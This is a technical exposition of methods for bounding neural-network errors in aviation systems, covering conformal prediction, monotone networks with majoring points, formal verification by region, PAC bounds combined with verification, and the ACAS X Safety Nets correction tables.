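Conformal prediction uses a similar argument to put an interval around each prediction. In the split version, the developers train the network on one part of the data and keep n examples for calibration. They calculate the absolute error |ŷ − y| on each calibration example and sort these errors from smallest to largest. For a permitted miss rate α, let q be the error in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For a new input x, the method outputs the interval

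from f̂(x) − q to f̂(x) + q

If the calibration examples and the new example are independent draws from the same distribution, then

1 − α ≤ Probability of [ the interval contains Y ] ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

The upper limit also requires that no two errors are equal. An example shows why the formula holds. If n = 999 and α = 0.01, q is the 990th smallest calibration error. Because the network is fixed, the error on the new example is a thousandth draw from the same distribution. This error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the sorted list, and the interval contains the correct value if the error is in one of the first 990 places.

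The method works for a network of any size, even a bad one, but a bad network gives a large q. Coverage alone is therefore little evidence of quality, and the engineer also has to compare q with the tolerance. Very small miss rates need very large calibration sets, because the position of q must not exceed n. For α = 0.01 the method needs at least 99 examples, and for a miss rate of one in a billion it needs at least 999,999,999.

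#### Average coverage and coverage for each input

The 99% in the example is an average over calibration sets as well as inputs. For any one set of 999 calibration examples, the coverage of the resulting intervals may be higher or lower, and for about one set in 20 it is below 98.4%. The exact binomial formula gives the corresponding upper limit on the failure rate, about 1.6%, for nine failures in 999 tests.

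The average over inputs can hide a larger problem. Suppose that 5% of approaches take place at dusk, and that the intervals contain the correct value in 80% of those cases and in every other case. The average coverage is

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.99

so the formula holds, although one interval in five is wrong at dusk. The engineer could calibrate separately on images taken at dusk, which gives those approaches their own q and their own coverage guarantee. But this works only for conditions that the engineer has identified and for which there are enough examples.

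No such method can guarantee useful coverage at every input without further assumptions. If inputs vary continuously, the calibration set will almost never contain the exact input that the aircraft meets next. The correct value at that input could be far from the values at all neighbouring inputs without any change in the calibration data.

Other uses of calibration also depend on the distribution. In *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (2024), a surrogate predicts the future states of a physical system, and an added error term widens the predicted set so that it contains the true states with a chosen probability. Almeida, Bravo and colleagues (2025) point out in *High Probability Risk Control Under Covariate Shift* that methods for controlling several risks with one calibration set assume that the calibration and target distributions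 are identical.

### A guarantee at every input of a monotone function

A guarantee for every input requires some knowledge of the correct outputs between the examples. Gauffriau, Malgouyres and Ducoffe (2021), in *Overestimation learning with guarantees*, assume that the reference function never decreases when an input increases. They divide the input domain into boxes, calculate the reference value at the upper corner of each box, and require the network's output at the lower corner to be at least that large. They call the lower corner, together with the required value, a majoring point.

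For example, suppose that the reference braking distance is 900 m at a landing speed of 55 m/s, and that one box runs from 50 to 55 m/s. The network must then output at least 900 m at 50 m/s. If the network is also non-decreasing, it outputs at least 900 m at 53 m/s too. The reference distance at 53 m/s is at most 900 m, so the network does not underestimate it. The same argument holds for every speed in the box and does not depend on a probability distribution.

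To make the network non-decreasing, Gauffriau and colleagues allow only non-negative weights and non-decreasing activation functions. After each training step, they set any negative weight to zero. They use tanh instead of ReLU because a ReLU network with non-negative weights can compute only convex functions. The slope of a convex function never decreases, so such a network would badly fit a reference function that rises steeply and then levels off.

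Training uses a loss that penalises underestimates more heavily than overestimates, but the network may still miss some of the required values. The developers can check the finished network at every majoring point, since there are finitely many. If it fails at any of them, they train again, with a larger network if necessary. Once the network passes at every point, the guarantee covers the whole domain, regardless of how training produced the weights.

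Gauffriau and colleagues tested the method on an aircraft simulation with six inputs. The aircraft compares the output with a threshold before launching an action, so an overestimate can prevent a safe launch but cannot cause an unsafe one.

| Training data | Root mean squared error | Share of tests overestimated | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference values | 3.3 | 65.1% | no |
| Reference values plus 300 | 302.6 | 100% | no |
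| Majoring points on a grid | 309.3 | 100% | yes |
| Majoring points adapted to the data | 445.7 | not given | yes |

The guaranteed error bound was almost a hundred times larger than the observed error. Most of this gap comes from the size of the boxes. The grid had 150,000 points, or about seven values for each of the six inputs, and the reference value at a box's upper corner exceeded the value at its lower corner by 262.7 on average. Halving the boxes' width along every input would require 64 times as many boxes. Gauffriau and colleagues also describe an algorithm that splits a box only if the reference varies too much within it, but acknowledge that the number of inputs must stay moderate for most functions. They considered the results acceptable for the application. The network has about 17,000 parameters and uses a tenth as much memory as the dataset.

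### Verifying the error region by region

Verification software does not require the network itself to be monotone. *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* (Clavière, 2025) describes a method from the avionics company Collins Aerospace. The engineers divide the input space into regions and set an error limit for the network in each. A solver then tries to prove that the error stays below the limit at every point in the region. If it cannot, the engineers sample or generate new data there and divide the region further, using rules that keep the amount of new data small.

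The solver uses abstract interpretation, which calculates with sets of values. The simplest version uses intervals. If inputs x and z both lie between 0 and 1, then 2x − 3z + 1 lies between −2 and 3, and applying a ReLU gives a range from 0 to 3. Repeating this for every unit gives a range that is certain to contain the network's output.

The range can be too wide because the interval method does not account for how units depend on one another. Suppose two units both compute max(0, x) and the output is their difference. The output is always 0, but for x between 0 and 1 the method gives a range from −1 to 1. Splitting the region into smaller ones gives tighter limits. For x between 0 and 0.5, the range is −0.5 to 0.5.

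To bound the error, the engineer also needs a range for the reference function. If the network's output lies between 4.1 and 4.6 in a region and the reference lies between 4.0 and 4.4, the error is at most 4.6 − 4.0 = 0.6. Samples alone cannot establish the reference range, because the function might jump between them. If the reference is monotone, its values at the region's two extreme corners are enough. Otherwise the engineer needs a limit on how fast it changes, or a formula that the software can analyse.

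Clavière restricts the method to functions with few inputs and a well-defined, bounded input space. He reports using it to formally verify the generalisation of a network that performs an avionics function. The number of inputs must be small because the number of regions grows exponentially with it. Five inputs with 20 intervals each give 3.2 million regions, and a 784-pixel image gives 2⁷⁸⁴ even with only two intervals per pixel.

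Ducoffe applied the same principle to braking distance. The reference was monotone, but the network did not have to be. The software bounded each unit between linear functions of the inputs, which keeps some of the dependence on the inputs that plain intervals lose. Splitting the regions into smaller ones tightened the bounds on the network's output without recalculating the reference. For ReLU networks, an exact solver could give a definite answer in under ten hours on a laptop.

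Verified limits can be fairly close to the actual error. Novello (2024) compared verified limits with errors estimated from large samples for networks that approximate two test functions. The limits were 0.098 and 0.53, which are 13% and 26% higher than the sampled errors of 0.087 and 0.42.

Proving a property over the whole input space takes longer than proving it over most of it. Ducoffe reports local robustness results for three ACAS Xu networks, with the input space divided into 304,000 boxes. A network is locally robust if small changes in the input do not change its advisory. A fast method that sometimes gives no answer proved this in 70–84% of the boxes within 7–15 minutes. A complete method took between about 4 and 198 hours. Ducoffe adds that existing solvers contain bugs, and that most analyse the network in its development software, so the result might not hold for the version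 on the aircraft.

*Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) concludes that existing deterministic methods do not scale to networks that label every pixel of an image. Sampling avoids this scaling problem but does not give certainty. In *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, for example, the number of samples does not depend on the number of inputs, but the guarantee holds only with high probability.

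### Combining verified regions with random tests

If software can verify only part of the input space, random tests might cover the rest. Walker and Lomuscio (2024), in *Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results*, propose such a combination for classifiers. They assume that a classifier makes no errors in some region, chosen independently of the test set, and argue that this should tighten the limit on the gap. In an example with 100 test points, an observed error rate of 0.05 and δ = 0.05, they calculate that verifying a region with 21% of the inputs halves the limit. With tests alone, Hoeffding's inequality would need four times as many points. (Their table lists an increase of 4,300% for this case, but the formula gives 300%.)

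The proposal is purely theoretical, and the improvement is smaller than it looks. In this example, Hoeffding's inequality limits the gap to 0.122, and halving that gives 0.061. The exact binomial limit for five failures in 100 tests is 0.102, which is only 0.052 above the observed failure rate and requires no verification.

Their main formula also gives limits that are too small when δ is very small. For example, if a verified region contains half of all inputs and a classifier is always wrong outside it, the classifier's error rate is 0.5. With a million test points and δ = 0.000001, the formula limits the gap to 0.0021, but the true probability of a larger gap is about nine in a million, or nine times δ. The proof assumes that test points in the verified region cannot affect the gap, but each of them has a loss of 0, which lowers the observed average.

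A simpler way to combine verification with testing is valid for both classifiers and regressors. Let v be the probability of the verified region. Every failure lies outside that region, so the overall failure probability is (1 − v) times the failure probability outside it. This does not improve the bound from n random tests drawn from the whole distribution if none of them fails. Only about n(1 − v) of the tests fall outside the region, so the bound on the failure probability there is about 3/(n(1 − v)), and multiplying by (1 − v) gives the usual 3/n.

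Fewer tests are needed because only inputs outside the verified region have to be tested. Suppose that the verified region contains 99% of operational inputs and that a simulator can draw random inputs from the remaining 1%. If 3,000 of them produce no failures, the failure probability there is at most 0.001, and the overall probability is at most 0.00001. Testing on inputs from the whole distribution would take 300,000 examples to reach the same limit. The engineer also has to establish v, the proportion of operational inputs in the verified region. Walker and Lomuscio show how to do this with a second random sample and a lower Clopper–Pearson limit.

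### Checking every input on a grid

If the inputs form a finite list and the correct output for each is available, the engineer can test the network on every input. Christensen and colleagues do this in their Safety Nets for HCAS and VCAS, the simplified horizontal and vertical versions of ACAS X. After training, they compare each network with the original table of advisories at every grid point. A second, much smaller table stores the correct advisory wherever the network is wrong. In use, the system checks this smaller table first and runs the network only if it finds no entry.

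The combined system therefore agrees with the original table at every grid point. This requires no assumption about a distribution or about training, because there are no unseen grid points. Christensen and colleagues train on the entire grid because they want the network to memorise it. If the network is poor, the system needs more corrections, but its results are equally correct.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
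|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Grid points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Approximate number of corrections | 7,500 | 814,000 |
| Size of all networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the correction tables | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Christensen and colleagues compare these totals with at least 4 GiB for a table-only version of ACAS X and with the 512 MB of memory in a current flight management computer. They estimate that more compact storage would reduce the VCAS total to about 20 MiB. Each advisory took less than 0.1 milliseconds to compute on a workstation.

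The final networks are classifiers, not regressors. Christensen and colleagues first compared regression networks, trained to reproduce the original table's scores, with networks trained only to pick the best advisory. The regression networks typically left at least ten times as many grid points to correct. Damour and colleagues (2021), who introduced Safety Nets, used regression networks that chose the right advisory in 95.4% and 95.8% of cases. They verified whole boxes of inputs instead of single points, but only for fixed aircraft speeds and one value of the time to closest approach.

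Christensen and colleagues' guarantee holds only at the grid points. In flight, the system rounds each input to the nearest grid point, whereas the original system interpolates between points, so the two may give different advisories. The HCAS grid has 41 values for each of its two angles. If these are evenly spaced, they are 9 degrees apart, and rounding can change an angle by up to 4.5 degrees.

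A finer grid or a wider range of conditions would make the correction table larger. Christensen and colleagues estimate that the full specification of ACAS Xu would need about 1.2 billion grid points for each subsystem. If the network were wrong at 0.35% of them, as in HCAS, the table for one subsystem would have 4.2 million entries. At the current 210 bytes per entry, it would need about 880 MB, more than the memory of the flight computer.

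The same arrangement could work for a regressor with few inputs. The correction table would store the correct output wherever the network's error exceeds the tolerance. For inputs between grid points, the engineer would also have to bound how much the correct output can change within half a grid step, and add that bound to the tolerance.
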